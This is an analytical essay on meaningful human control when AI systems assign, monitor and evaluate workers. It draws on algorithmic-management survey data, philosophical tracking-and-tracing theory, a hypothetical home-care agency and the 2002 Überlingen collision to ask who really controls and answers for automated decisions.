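# Meaningful human control when AI systems coordinate or supervise people

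## AI systems that direct people

An AI supervisor is an AI system that assigns tasks to people, instructs them, monitors them or evaluates them. Some AI supervisors also recommend discipline or dismissal. Debate about human control over AI has mostly concerned machines that act while a person stands by to stop them, such as self-driving cars, rather than software that decides what people do.

Meaningful human control is control strong enough that a system responds to relevant human reasons and responsible people answer for its outcomes. Even when people carry out every step, whether a system meets this standard depends on which people one means and what they can change.

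### What an AI supervisor does

Workplace software now allocates tasks, sets shifts, assesses performance, influences pay and recommends disciplinary measures, as the labour lawyers Aloisi and De Stefano wrote in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (2026). This is called algorithmic management, whether or not the software uses AI. The OECD policy brief *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* lists fifteen uses. Some instruct workers, for example by drawing up schedules or assigning clients to them. Others monitor things such as working hours, location, fatigue and the tone of phone calls. The rest evaluate workers by setting targets, keeping leaderboards, and rewarding or punishing them.

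The newest AI supervisors are AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, payments or scheduling software. An agent with authority over staff can break a goal into tasks, give them to people or machines, and adjust the plan as results come in, as a project manager does. Engineers call this orchestration. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) describes such a "Manager Agent". A person called the stakeholder states a goal. The agent turns it into a graph of tasks that shows which must wait for others, and matches each task to a worker by skill, availability and cost. It can inspect a task's logs, message the worker, and split, delete or reassign the task. Its score rises when the work is finished in line with the stakeholder's weighting of cost, speed and quality, and falls when the agent breaks constraints.

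Their formal model represents the manager and the workers, and can also represent the stakeholder, but it doesn't represent the person who receives the work. That person's needs can enter the model only through the stakeholder's preferences or through a constraint that somebody thought to write down.

This reverses the usual arrangement, in which a person supervises a machine. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, treats delegation as the transfer of authority and responsibility as well as tasks. A human can delegate to an AI, and an AI can delegate to another AI or to a human. The paper notes that writers have focused mostly on the first case. When an AI delegates to a human, the authority still has a human source, the deploying organisation, which is the firm or public body that puts the AI supervisor to work and sets its goals.

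### Four people in one decision

A hypothetical home-care agency has 200 care workers, who help clients wash, eat and take their medicine at home. An AI supervisor schedules the visits and sends instructions to the workers' phones. One day it instructs a care worker to cut a visit from 45 minutes to 20. She arrives and sees that the client is unwell.

At least four people are involved in that shortened visit. The agency's owner set the goal, perhaps months earlier, of covering every visit with the available staff and keeping overtime down. An overseer in the office can review and change the schedule. The care worker carries out the instruction, and the client receives the shorter visit.

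If the agency announces that a human is involved in every decision, it could mean the owner, who chose the objective, the overseer, who has a screen and a login, or the care worker, who makes the visits. It could even mean the client, if the agency collects satisfaction ratings and feeds them back into the schedule. The claim would be true in each case, but that person's involvement would not necessarily change the length of a 20-minute visit.

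The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reserves the term "human oversight" for the active involvement of at least one operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. In the home-care agency, only the person in the office fits that description, and only if she actually checks the system's decisions. The owner can change the goal but does not follow individual visits. The care worker is well placed to evaluate this particular decision but may have no way to change it short of disobeying.

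The EDPS writes mainly about decisions such as those on benefit claims or exam grades, where an organisation deploys a system, an operator monitors it, and the outcome affects someone outside the organisation. The care worker does not fit neatly into any one of these roles, because the schedule sets her own hours and pace, and she also carries out what it decides about the client.

The case is awkward because the care worker knows that the client is ill but lacks the authority to restore the 25 minutes. The overseer has that authority but is looking at a schedule, and the AI supervisor has only the data it receives. The visit can therefore end too early even if nobody is careless or ill-intentioned.

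### From dispatch software to language-model managers

Most of this predates chatbots. Algorithmic management has existed in some form since the 1990s, according to Alessio Bertolini of the Oxford Internet Institute (quoted in Euronews, 2025). *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) traces it a little further back, to the personal computers that entered workplaces in the 1980s. Once work passed through computers, employers could record it, analyse it and eventually steer it. In the older arrangement, a dispatcher or shift manager consulted the software and then gave the orders.

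Ride-hailing companies removed the human dispatcher from routine work. Tomašev and colleagues describe systems in ride-hailing and logistics that allocate and sequence jobs, set performance measures and use data to enforce norms of behaviour. Remote-work platforms manage desk workers, including software developers and online teachers, in much the same way. Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on living and working conditions, and the European Labour Authority surveyed workers in this group (Eurofound, *Algorithmic control*, 2026). According to WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026), three-quarters of respondents reported constant time tracking and half reported surveillance of their screens.

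Conventional employers followed, especially in finance, information and communications, and transport, so a bank clerk or lorry driver with a permanent contract may now also get tasks from a program.

A dispatch system chooses from a fixed set of options, such as which driver to send to which pickup and by what route. A language model can take a loosely worded goal, decide what needs doing, write the instructions in full sentences and reply when the worker objects. It can also recruit workers. RentAHuman, a marketplace built for AI agents to hire people, opened in February 2026 and reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks, according to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026). That figure shows people's willingness to be hired more than how often agents hire them. AI agents have hired people in at least a few places, including a San Francisco shop whose agent took on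 two full-time workers, as Fortune (2026) reported. Researchers have also begun to study how language models behave as managers. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026) tested 21 models in the role of a manager who must choose between an AI worker and a human for each project, sometimes with the AI better at the task and the human likely to enjoy it.

### How common it is

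In October 2026 the European Commission published a Eurobarometer survey of small, medium-sized and mid-cap firms in the EU. Of the firms surveyed, 42% already used AI or algorithmic management and another 21% planned to, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters*. Most firms using these tools called their use limited and experimental.

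The survey's definition includes systems without AI and tools that only make recommendations, according to RTTNews' *EU Survey Highlights Growing Use Of AI In European Companies* (2026), so the 42% is not the share of firms with an AI supervisor. Among firms using these systems, the most common application, at 47%, was customer service and client relations, which need not involve directing workers. Another 36% of users, or roughly 15% of all firms surveyed, monitored performance with them, and 30%, or roughly 13% of all firms, used them for logistics, planning and staff scheduling. Almost half of the companies said they did not trust AI or automated systems with decisions about staff.

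The OECD found much higher rates than the Eurobarometer when it surveyed over 6,000 mid-level managers. In the United States, 90% said their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average for France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79%, and Japan's figure was 40%. A good part of the difference between the surveys must come from the OECD's definition, which counts a firm if it has any one of fifteen tools, including software that only collects data on workers without processing it. The OECD itself attributes the high rates to this broad definition.

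But more than three-quarters of US managers said their firms provided ten or more of the fifteen tools, so breadth alone cannot explain the American result. In the four European countries, far more firms used software to instruct workers (69%) than to evaluate them (35%). Across all six countries, only 14% of firms had tools that sanction poor performance, while 23% had tools that reward good performance.

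Workers give lower numbers than managers, as one would expect, since a firm counts as a user even if its software affects only one department. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) reports that, in a 2024 survey of working conditions, 19% of EU employees said that a computer program monitors their performance, 18% that one allocates their tasks and 10% that one determines their working hours. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues surveyed 70,316 people from late 2024 into 2025 and found that 24% of EU workers have their working time allocated automatically, more than twice Eurofound's 10%. Differences in wording probably account for some of the gap, since people may well say that software produces their schedule and still feel that a manager determines their hours.

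None of these figures separates language-model managers from ordinary scheduling software. The safest conclusion is that software already routinely directs some of the work of a large minority of Europeans, and that AI agents do a small, uncounted part of this directing.

In the same 2024 survey, reported in Eurofound's *A new world of work*, 26% of respondents said that a computer program decides some elements of their work. Just over half of them, or 15% of the whole sample, said there was a clear procedure for raising a disagreement with an automated decision. That leaves around one worker in nine who is subject to such decisions and reports no clear way to contest them.

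### In, on and out of the loop

Firms tend to describe their own practice in more reassuring terms. Calea Europeană's *Eurobarometru* reports that in the October Eurobarometer, 90% of firms said that people take the decisions and 2% said they used fully automated systems. Answers like these draw on terms that engineers and regulators also use. A human is "in the loop" when a person approves each decision before it takes effect. A human is "on the loop" when the system decides by itself while a person watches and can step in. People are "out of the loop" when nobody approves or watches the decisions.

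AI managers are moving away from requiring human approval. Masters and colleagues present their Manager Agent as a deliberate move from a human "in the loop" to a human "on the loop", who keeps the objectives and general oversight while the agent handles moment-to-moment operational detail. They see this as a gain because it relieves people of coordination work. In Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021), Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen are much more critical of the shift. They say engineers originally required a human in the loop who could halt the system, and policymakers then adopted "on the loop" to move humans further away from it.

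Their example of a person with real control is Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty in the Soviet air defence forces in 1983 when the equipment signalled a nuclear attack. He correctly judged it to be a malfunction. He had 30 minutes to decide, understood how such a system could fail, and had the power to override it. Without any one of these, he would still have been in the loop but could hardly have done what he did.

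The home-care agency shows how quickly such conditions disappear in an ordinary office. If each of the 200 care workers makes ten visits a day and the overseer must approve every one, she has 2,000 approvals to give, or about 14 seconds for each in an eight-hour day without breaks. She is in the loop, but she has time to do little more than press a button. The EDPS cites the term "quasi-automation" for arrangements in which a person formally decides but in practice goes along with the system. It gives the example of police in Durham, England, who introduced a tool in 2017 that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the rating.

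An overseer on the loop no longer has to approve each decision, but she relies on a dashboard that shows only what somebody decided to measure. If it flags late arrivals and missed visits, a 20-minute visit that starts and ends on schedule will look like a success, even if 20 minutes is too short. She could intervene, but nothing prompts her to. Leins and Kaspersen add that people who watch largely autonomous systems get bored and stop paying attention. Tomašev and colleagues consider it crucial to ask how many AI agents one person can reliably oversee before fatigue and errors set in, and the answer varies with the goal and the field of work.

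The labels can also make control look weaker than it is. Suppose the agency dropped approvals, forbade the AI supervisor to shorten any visit below 30 minutes, and let care workers extend a visit whenever a client seemed ill. The office would count as out of the loop, because no one there would approve or watch individual visits. Yet a sick client would be much better protected than under the 2,000 approvals, because the care worker who noticed the illness could stay longer. The EDPS (2026) similarly states in a checklist that the effectiveness of oversight depends largely on how an organisation designs it and carries it out.

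The care worker is the hardest person to classify as in or out of the loop. Every instruction passes through her, and she can see what the overseer and the AI supervisor cannot, but she has no authority over the schedule. A firm could cite her presence as proof of human control while forbidding her to use her judgement. Theories of meaningful human control therefore require more than a person's presence in the process. The system's behaviour must respond to reasons such as the client's illness (the tracking condition), and the outcome must be traceable to someone who understood the system and their own responsibility for it (the tracing condition).

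## What meaningful human control requires

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. By 2013 the British government had promised Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons, compared this promise with a Ministry of Defence doctrine note. According to the note, letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be only a small technical step, and could be entirely legal if the system properly assessed the rules of war. Because the government could promise human control and still keep the option of such aircraft open, Article 36 wanted a commitment to "meaningful" human control.

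Its paper set out the minimum requirements for such control. The people who plan and launch an attack must have adequate information about the target area, why a particular target was suggested, the aims of the mission and the likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. These requirements apply to each individual attack. According to the paper, somebody always sets some parameters for a mission, and that alone is not enough.

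By this standard, the owner of the home-care agency does not control the shortened visit, because her decision to cover every visit and keep overtime down only sets parameters. The care worker's presence adds little control either. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) added that control must amount to more than pressing a button when a computer says to, and a care worker who taps "accept" on her phone does little more than that.

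### Responsibility for ordinary actions

Article 36 listed what an operator needs without explaining why those things amount to control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, supplied a theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of when people are responsible for everyday actions, which holds that a person is responsible for an action if she has "guidance control" over it.

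A person has guidance control only if the way they decide is moderately responsive to reasons. Deciding in the same way, they would recognise a strong reason to act differently, and act on it, in a wide enough range of circumstances. Suppose an agoraphobic man sees someone in the street whom he could safely rescue. He accepts that he ought to help but stays indoors, so the way he decides fails the test.

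The mechanism must also be the person's own. She must believe, on good evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame her for the effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has adopted the coin as her way of deciding, so she can't blame it afterwards. A brainwashed person doesn't meet the condition, even if she responds very well to reasons, because the reasons are somebody else's.

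Fischer and Ravizza were thinking mainly of a mechanism inside one person's head. The Delft philosophers extended it to include software, machines and other people. They could do this because Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, who hold that people can be responsible even if their actions have ordinary causes. On that view, having a computer in the chain of causes does not by itself remove a person's responsibility.

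### Tracking and tracing

The tracking condition adapts the idea of responsiveness to reasons. It requires a system to respond to the moral reasons people have in the situation at hand, and to do so in a way that others can check. This holds however much software or equipment separates a person from the final effect.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took the notion of tracking from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let P be a fact that matters, such as "this client is ill", and let M be the agency's method of finding out. M tracks P if two conditionals hold:

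- If P were true, M would indicate P.
- If P were false, M would not indicate P.

Both concern what would happen in other circumstances, so a good record is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It made no errors, but only because it detected snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. An AI supervisor that predicts the length of a visit from the length of past visits could have the same defect. Its predictions will look accurate until a client who normally needs little help falls ill.

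The system must respond to people's reasons as well as to the facts. If the agency decided that nobody just home from hospital should get a short visit, the schedule should change. How responsive the system must be depends on the setting. The two philosophers suggest that a healthcare robot should respond more to signs of distress than a robot in a commercial setting should.

The tracing condition adapts the idea that a mechanism must be one's own. At least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system must

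- (a) understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have; and
- (b) understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of those effects and their own role.

The name comes from cases such as that of a drunk driver, who could not drive properly at the moment of the crash but whose responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. By the same reasoning, operators have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. An overseer who takes the job at the agency should find out whether she can lengthen a visit in time to help, and the vendor must not make this unreasonably hard to discover.

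The same person has to satisfy both (a) and (b). Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave the moral decisions to commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Together they meet both requirements, but no one person does, which creates a responsibility gap.

A system can satisfy tracking but not tracing. For example, an AI supervisor might reliably lengthen a visit whenever a care worker reports that a client has symptoms. The vendor's engineers know that retraining the software could undo this behaviour, but they consider clients' safety the agency's responsibility. The agency's owner accepts this responsibility but believes the software will always keep clients safe. Nobody both understands the risk and feels responsible for it, so the agency may well learn of a change only when a client comes to harm.

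Tracing can also hold when tracking fails. Another owner tests the software, finds that it ignores most reports of illness, and buys it anyway because she has no other way to cover the winter's visits. She wants sick clients to get more time and tells their families that she will take responsibility for any harm. She understands both the system and her responsibility, so tracing holds, but tracking fails because the schedule does not respond to a reason that she, her staff and the clients all share.

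An owner who did not care about sick clients would be a different case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it in an unlawful attack to gain an advantage. They conclude that both conditions are met, because the weapon responds to her reasons, though bad, and she is plainly culpable. Meaningful human control is therefore compatible with treating people badly, so anyone who wants workers and clients to be treated decently has to ask for more than control.

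### Distant and close reasons

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later ordered reasons by their distance from a system's behaviour. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes close ("proximal") reasons as near to the action in time and narrow in content, like the intention to brake now. Distant ("distal") reasons are further off and broader, and include plans, values, role commitments and institutional norms. A self-driving car can respond to every close reason and still fail to carry out the driver's plan to get home safely.

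In the agency, the law and professional standards of care are the most distant reasons. The owner's plan to limit overtime is closer, and the overseer's aims for today's schedule are closer still. The care worker's intention to stay with this client for another 25 minutes is the closest.

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, describes a sample rule for conflicts that came with the ordering, under which no close reason may override a more distant one. In a car, this rule lets the software take over from a driver who is about to cause a collision. In the agency, the owner's overtime plan would override the care worker's intention to stay. But she intends to stay because the client is ill, and the standards of care, which are more distant still, would override the overtime plan. So the rule protects the client only if somebody has entered the standards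 of care into the software along with the overtime target, which is much easier to enter because it is a number.

### Properties that designers can build

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) translated tracking and tracing into four properties of a system. Their examples are self-driving cars and a hiring tool that scores applicants' video interviews.

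A system should have an explicit "moral operational design domain" that sets out the situations in which it may operate, and the AI should stay within it. The domain covers what the system ought to do as well as what it can do. A hammer can injure people, for example, but that isn't its proper use. The agency might let the AI supervisor shorten routine visits but forbid it to change the first visit after a hospital stay.

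People and AI should also have compatible representations of the task and of one another's limits. In hiring, the software needs to measure what the employer and the applicants both mean by competence. In home care, the software may count a visit as completed when the care worker has checked in and out, whereas to her "completed" may mean that the client has eaten and is safe.

Responsibility should match authority and ability. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule that one can write as an inequality:

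responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should be responsible only for what they have authority over, and should have authority only over what they are able to control. The overseer has more authority than ability because they can't see the client. The care worker has no authority over the length of the visit, so an agency that blames her for leaving a sick client on schedule breaks this rule.

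Finally, explicit links should connect the AI's actions to human decisions. The owner who sets the penalty for overtime should be aware that she is responsible for what the software will do with it, and anyone who investigates a 20-minute visit should be able to find the decisions that produced it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition, which an owner could satisfy without leaving any record.

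They also concede that the boundaries of the moral domain will remain unclear, because people disagree about morals and many of the relevant considerations are hard to measure. They want people, rather than the AI, to decide when the system should go outside its limits.

### What one overseer needs

All of this describes whole systems. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, asked what the individual supervising an AI system needs in order to do any good. They took the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and arrived at four conditions:

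- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, the risk and the action that would avert it.
- Self-control: the person can choose a course of action and follow through, which boredom or exhaustion may prevent.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk.

According to Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough for moral responsibility, so they summarise an overseer's effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. An overseer who knows they could prevent a harm but does not care enough to act is therefore fully responsible for it but ineffective. They also exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or actions that nobody in the workplace takes into account.

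To apply these conditions to the agency, we assume that the owner chose the software and its targets after a sales presentation. The overseer has had two days' training and can change any visit. The care worker can accept an instruction on her phone or type a comment, which the office reads the next morning.

| Condition | Owner | Overseer | Care worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking: the schedule responds to her reasons | For coverage and overtime, but not for clients' safety | Only when she edits a visit | No |
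| Tracing (a): she understands the system and its effects | She knows the targets, but not how the software trades them off | Partly | She sees the effects on clients, but not how the system works |
| Tracing (b): she understands that others may hold her responsible | In general, but not for individual visits | Yes, unless she thinks the vendor answers for the schedule | For her own conduct, but not for the schedule |
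| Causal power | Large but slow | Immediate | Only by disobeying |
| Epistemic access | She does not follow individual visits | She sees times, but not clients | She sees that the client is ill |
| Self-control | Yes | Doubtful with 2,000 visits a day | Weakened if she fears dismissal |
| Fitting intentions | Mixed, since she also wants to save money | Probably, unless the owner judges her on overtime | Yes |

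Nobody passes every test, though in theory the overseer comes closest, and the agency would no doubt name her if a regulator asked who was in control. She does worst on epistemic access, where the care worker does best. The comment box should let the care worker pass information to her, but it is a pseudo-option because the office doesn't read comments until the next morning.

The agency could give the care worker a call button that the overseer must answer within a few minutes. Letting care workers extend visits themselves seems better for a sudden illness, but it would not give any of them control of the whole schedule. The software may take the extra minutes from other clients, so somebody in the office still has to understand how it makes up the time and accept responsibility for the result.

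### Before, during and after the visit

Sterz and colleagues use "oversight" for intervention at any stage of a system's operation. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, separate oversight from control. Control happens before or during operation, at the operational level, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, repair the damage or create incentives to do better. Oversight can prevent a failure only with the help of control, since an alert about a short visit, for example, achieves nothing if no one can lengthen the visit.

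In this usage, the overseer exercises control when she restores the missing 25 minutes while the care worker is still in the house. Reading a list of yesterday's short visits is oversight, which may improve next week's schedule but comes too late for this client. An agency that promises "human oversight" might mean only that someone reads the list.

The distinction depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood note that an automated production line with human inspectors can be described either as a machine with separate human oversight or as a single system with a human in the loop. In the agency, a care worker who stays longer corrects the system from outside if the system is only the software, but her decision is part of the system's operation if the system includes the staff. The Delft philosophers use the wider boundary.

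Baum and colleagues consider AI agents that take many small steps. Approving each step would defeat the purpose of having an agent, but reviewing the overall pattern may reveal a harm only after it has happened. They therefore propose "anticipatory oversight" as a complement to intervention. The person who deploys the agent, whom they call the principal, writes a "normative agenda" before it starts. The agenda states the agent's purposes and their priority, the limits of its authority, the considerations to weigh when the rules do not settle a question, and the conditions under which it must hand a decision to a person. The principal later inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda.

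Their example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week most of those meetings are with students, whom she is committed to mentoring. No single refusal reveals the pattern. An AI supervisor could likewise have a plausible reason for shortening each visit and still take the most time from the client who never complains.

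Baum and colleagues present the agenda as a practical way to make an agent track distant reasons. They also hold the principal answerable for the results, even if she was not at fault, because she could have taken precautions. In the agency, that would make it much harder for the owner to shift responsibility to the vendor or the overseer.

Managers have long delegated work to people without writing down everything that matters. Human subordinates absorb an organisation's values through training and experience, as Baum and colleagues note, and a manager can ask whether they understand why something is important. Neither works reliably with an AI agent, so the principal has to make her reasons explicit. The agency's care workers already have the relevant training and experience, but the AI supervisor stands between them and the owner. If the owner writes its agenda without consulting them,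 she will probably leave out much of what they know.

### Objections

Critics complain that the concept is vague. UNIDIR, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, observed that Article 36 had asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks, but the phrase was spreading without the last three words, so it could refer to control over weapon systems, their critical functions or individual attacks. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, still found no universally accepted definition. The agency could exploit the same ambiguity by claiming control over "the scheduling process" when no one controls any particular visit.

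Defenders can answer that people who use the phrase need only say what they want control over, and that the conditions identify clear failures even without an exact threshold. The schedule's failure to account for illness, for example, violates the conditions however they are interpreted. This answer works well for the worst cases but less well for borderline ones because, as Kozlovski notes, the framework deliberately leaves open how well the responsible person must understand the system. That person might need to know only how the system usually behaves, or might need expert knowledge of its inner logic. A firm that sets its own threshold will be tempted to require little understanding.

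Kozlovski's main objection is that reasons often fail to settle what to do. He borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist. Neither career is better, but they are not exactly equal either, because a slightly higher salary for the lawyer need not decide the matter. Kozlovski argues that existing versions of tracking do not deal with such cases. Even if a designer restricts the system to good reasons, confines it to a moral domain or ranks its reasons by distance, two options may still remain.

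Suppose the agency has 25 spare minutes, which could go to a lonely client who would like company or to a client who could, with patience, learn to dress himself again. The software will pick one anyway, perhaps because of a number somebody entered for another purpose. This also weakens tracing, since the owner could give equally good reasons for either choice.

Kozlovski leaves the solution to future research, but he discusses the philosopher Ruth Chang's view that a person in this position can create a reason for one option by committing herself to it. If she is right, such choices should go to people, and the care workers and clients have a better claim to make them than the software does. The software would first have to detect that the existing reasons don't settle the choice, which may be the harder part.

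The most serious objection to applying the theory to AI supervisors is that it does not specify whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven admit that their definition requires only human reasons, which may belong to operators, designers, legislators or others.

In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that a system must track normative reasons, which actually count in favour of an action, rather than motivating reasons, which move someone to act. The client's illness is then a reason for a longer visit even if the owner is indifferent to it. But as Veluwenkamp recognises, if a reason applies to everyone alike, a system that tracks it does not track anyone in particular, so tracking no longer helps to identify who is responsible. Kozlovski adds that people's actual motives sometimes deserve respect even when they are unwise. For example, a client may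 want the care worker to leave after 20 minutes simply because she likes to be alone.

Baum and colleagues reply that a person's reasons depend on their role. A supervisor has reasons to make time for her students that a stranger lacks, so a system that tracks those reasons tracks hers. They accept that this restricts their account to cases with a principal in a definite role. In the agency, the owner has to keep the business solvent, the care worker has a duty to the client she is with, and the client has a claim to decide what happens in her own home. Their roles explain what each of them has reason to want, but not whose reasons the schedule should follow when they disagree.

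The same disagreement can arise over a self-driving car, whose passengers and other road users want different things. But the car's brakes and sensors have no reasons of their own, whereas the care worker who carries out the agency's decision does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include human operators in the system whose behaviour must vary with the relevant reasons. If the relevant reasons are the owner's, tracking improves as care workers follow the owner's targets more exactly, and ideal care workers would never act on their own observations. The agency would then resemble the agoraphobic man, since someone in it would recognise that the client needs help, but the client would not get it.

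If the care worker's reasons count too, the schedule must sometimes change to accommodate them, and she becomes one of the people in control. The agency's owner then has less control over the agency than she would have over a fleet of cars. Tracking is compatible with either arrangement. Choosing between them means deciding how much authority care workers should have over their own work, which better software cannot settle.

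## AI that acts itself and AI that directs people who act

The same planning software can run a warehouse robot that fetches boxes or a headset that tells a person which boxes to fetch. The robot is an example of direct control, in which the AI carries out the task itself, through software or a machine. With the headset, the AI directs a person who carries out the task. Whether having a person act makes the AI easier to control depends on four separate questions: who chooses the action, who performs it, who can stop it, and who answers for it.

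### Five cases

The table below applies these questions to five cases. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes two of them, a fleet of robots that a safety operator watches on a dashboard and a clinician whose intensive-care unit has a system that warns of patients in danger. The care worker in the table is the one from the home-care agency whose AI supervisor cut a sick client's visit from 45 minutes to 20.

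| Case | Who chooses the action? | Who performs it? | Who can stop it? | Who answers for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot | The software | The robot | The safety operator | The firm, or the manufacturer if the robot is defective |
| Picker with a headset | The software, which picks the shelf, the item and the order of work | The picker | The picker can pause, and a shift manager can change the task | The firm for the plan, the picker for wrong items |
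| Driver using navigation | The driver, who sets the destination and can ignore the route | The driver | The driver | The driver |
| Clinician with a warning system | The clinician, after seeing an alert | The clinician | The clinician or a senior colleague | The clinician and the hospital |
| Care worker under an AI supervisor | The AI supervisor, within the owner's goals | The care worker | The overseer, or the care worker if she disobeys | Unclear: the owner, the overseer or the care worker |

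A person performs the act in every case except the robot's, so the driver and the care worker do not differ on that question. They differ because the driver is the answer to all four questions, while the care worker's case involves three people and a program. Responsibility is clearer in the robot's case than one might expect, because a firm whose robot injures somebody has no worker to blame.

Baum and Laux compare a person in the loop to a "gate", because the process cannot go ahead without them, and a person on the loop to a "switch", because they can only redirect it. On this view, the care worker is a gate for the visit itself, since nobody helps the client wash unless she turns up, but she is neither a gate nor a switch for the decision to shorten the visit.

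### Two commands over Überlingen

Airline pilots must obey an onboard machine even when a human air traffic controller orders the opposite. This rule is hard to reconcile with the view that a machine should never have final authority over a trained person.

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which regulations call by the generic name ACAS, tells pilots how to avoid a collision while they fly the aircraft. It uses fixed rules and does not depend on ground equipment. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, works out their paths from the replies, and recalculates the time to closest approach every second. Above 20,000 feet, it gives a warning ("traffic, traffic") when 48 seconds remain and a command, known as a resolution advisory, at 35 seconds. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb, climb" and the other "descend, descend".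 The usual command requires a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute, and TCAS can raise this to 2,500 or reverse the direction if the danger persists.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, on Lake Constance. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the next minute in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). A single controller in Zurich was handling both planes, and a third aircraft on another screen, while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone system and the visual collision warning on his screens. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to phone him eleven times without success.

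The Zurich controller noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, as its crew began descending, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's captain followed TCAS. In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official function on that flight pointed out the command to climb, and the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction and told them the Boeing was to their right, when it was to their left. Both aircraft kept descending. TCAS commanded the Boeing to descend faster and the Tupolev to climb faster, but they collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people died.

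According to the BFU, the controller's instruction would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened. TCAS would presumably have prevented it too if both crews had obeyed it. When the controller gave his instruction, he could not have known that it conflicted with a TCAS command, because TCAS did not send its commands to the ground. He later missed the Boeing crew's radio report.

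The rules on TCAS also contradicted each other. One document from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) required pilots to avoid manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS command. Another described TCAS as a way to "assist" pilots and preserved their "best judgement and full authority". The Tupolev's own manual treated the controller's instructions and the crew's lookout as the most important protection, and TCAS as an additional instrument. BFU listed these contradictions among the causes, and in October 2002 it recommended that ICAO require pilots to obey TCAS whatever a controller said.

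The same problem arose in another incident, which the journalist David Learmount described. A Boeing 767 crew followed a controller's instruction to climb while an Airbus crew climbed on a TCAS command. The aircraft missed each other by 400 feet vertically and half a kilometre horizontally.

The CAA's current *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, which Britain kept from EU law, requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller may not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. The controller also stops being responsible for keeping the aircraft apart from others that the manoeuvre affects. The pilot in command, however, remains responsible under the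 CAA's *SERA.3201 General* for taking whatever action will best avert a collision.

TCAS therefore selects the manoeuvre, the pilots perform it or refuse it for safety reasons, and the pilot in command is responsible for it. The pilot's position looks similar to the care worker's, which raises the question of why so many people accept it.

### Why machine authority is acceptable here

TCAS has one narrow task, and its authority ends when it announces "clear of conflict". Everyone on board shares its purpose. People set its rules in advance, after public argument about what had gone wrong, and can change those rules again.

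It also tends to have better information than the people it overrules. FlightGlobal reported that the controller's radar is less accurate and slower to update, particularly when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. Pilots can misjudge what they see, or look at the wrong aircraft. The Tupolev's navigator thought the Boeing would pass beneath them. *SIB 2013-11R1* (2013), from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), warns about crews who read their manuals as permission to disregard a command because of what they can see.

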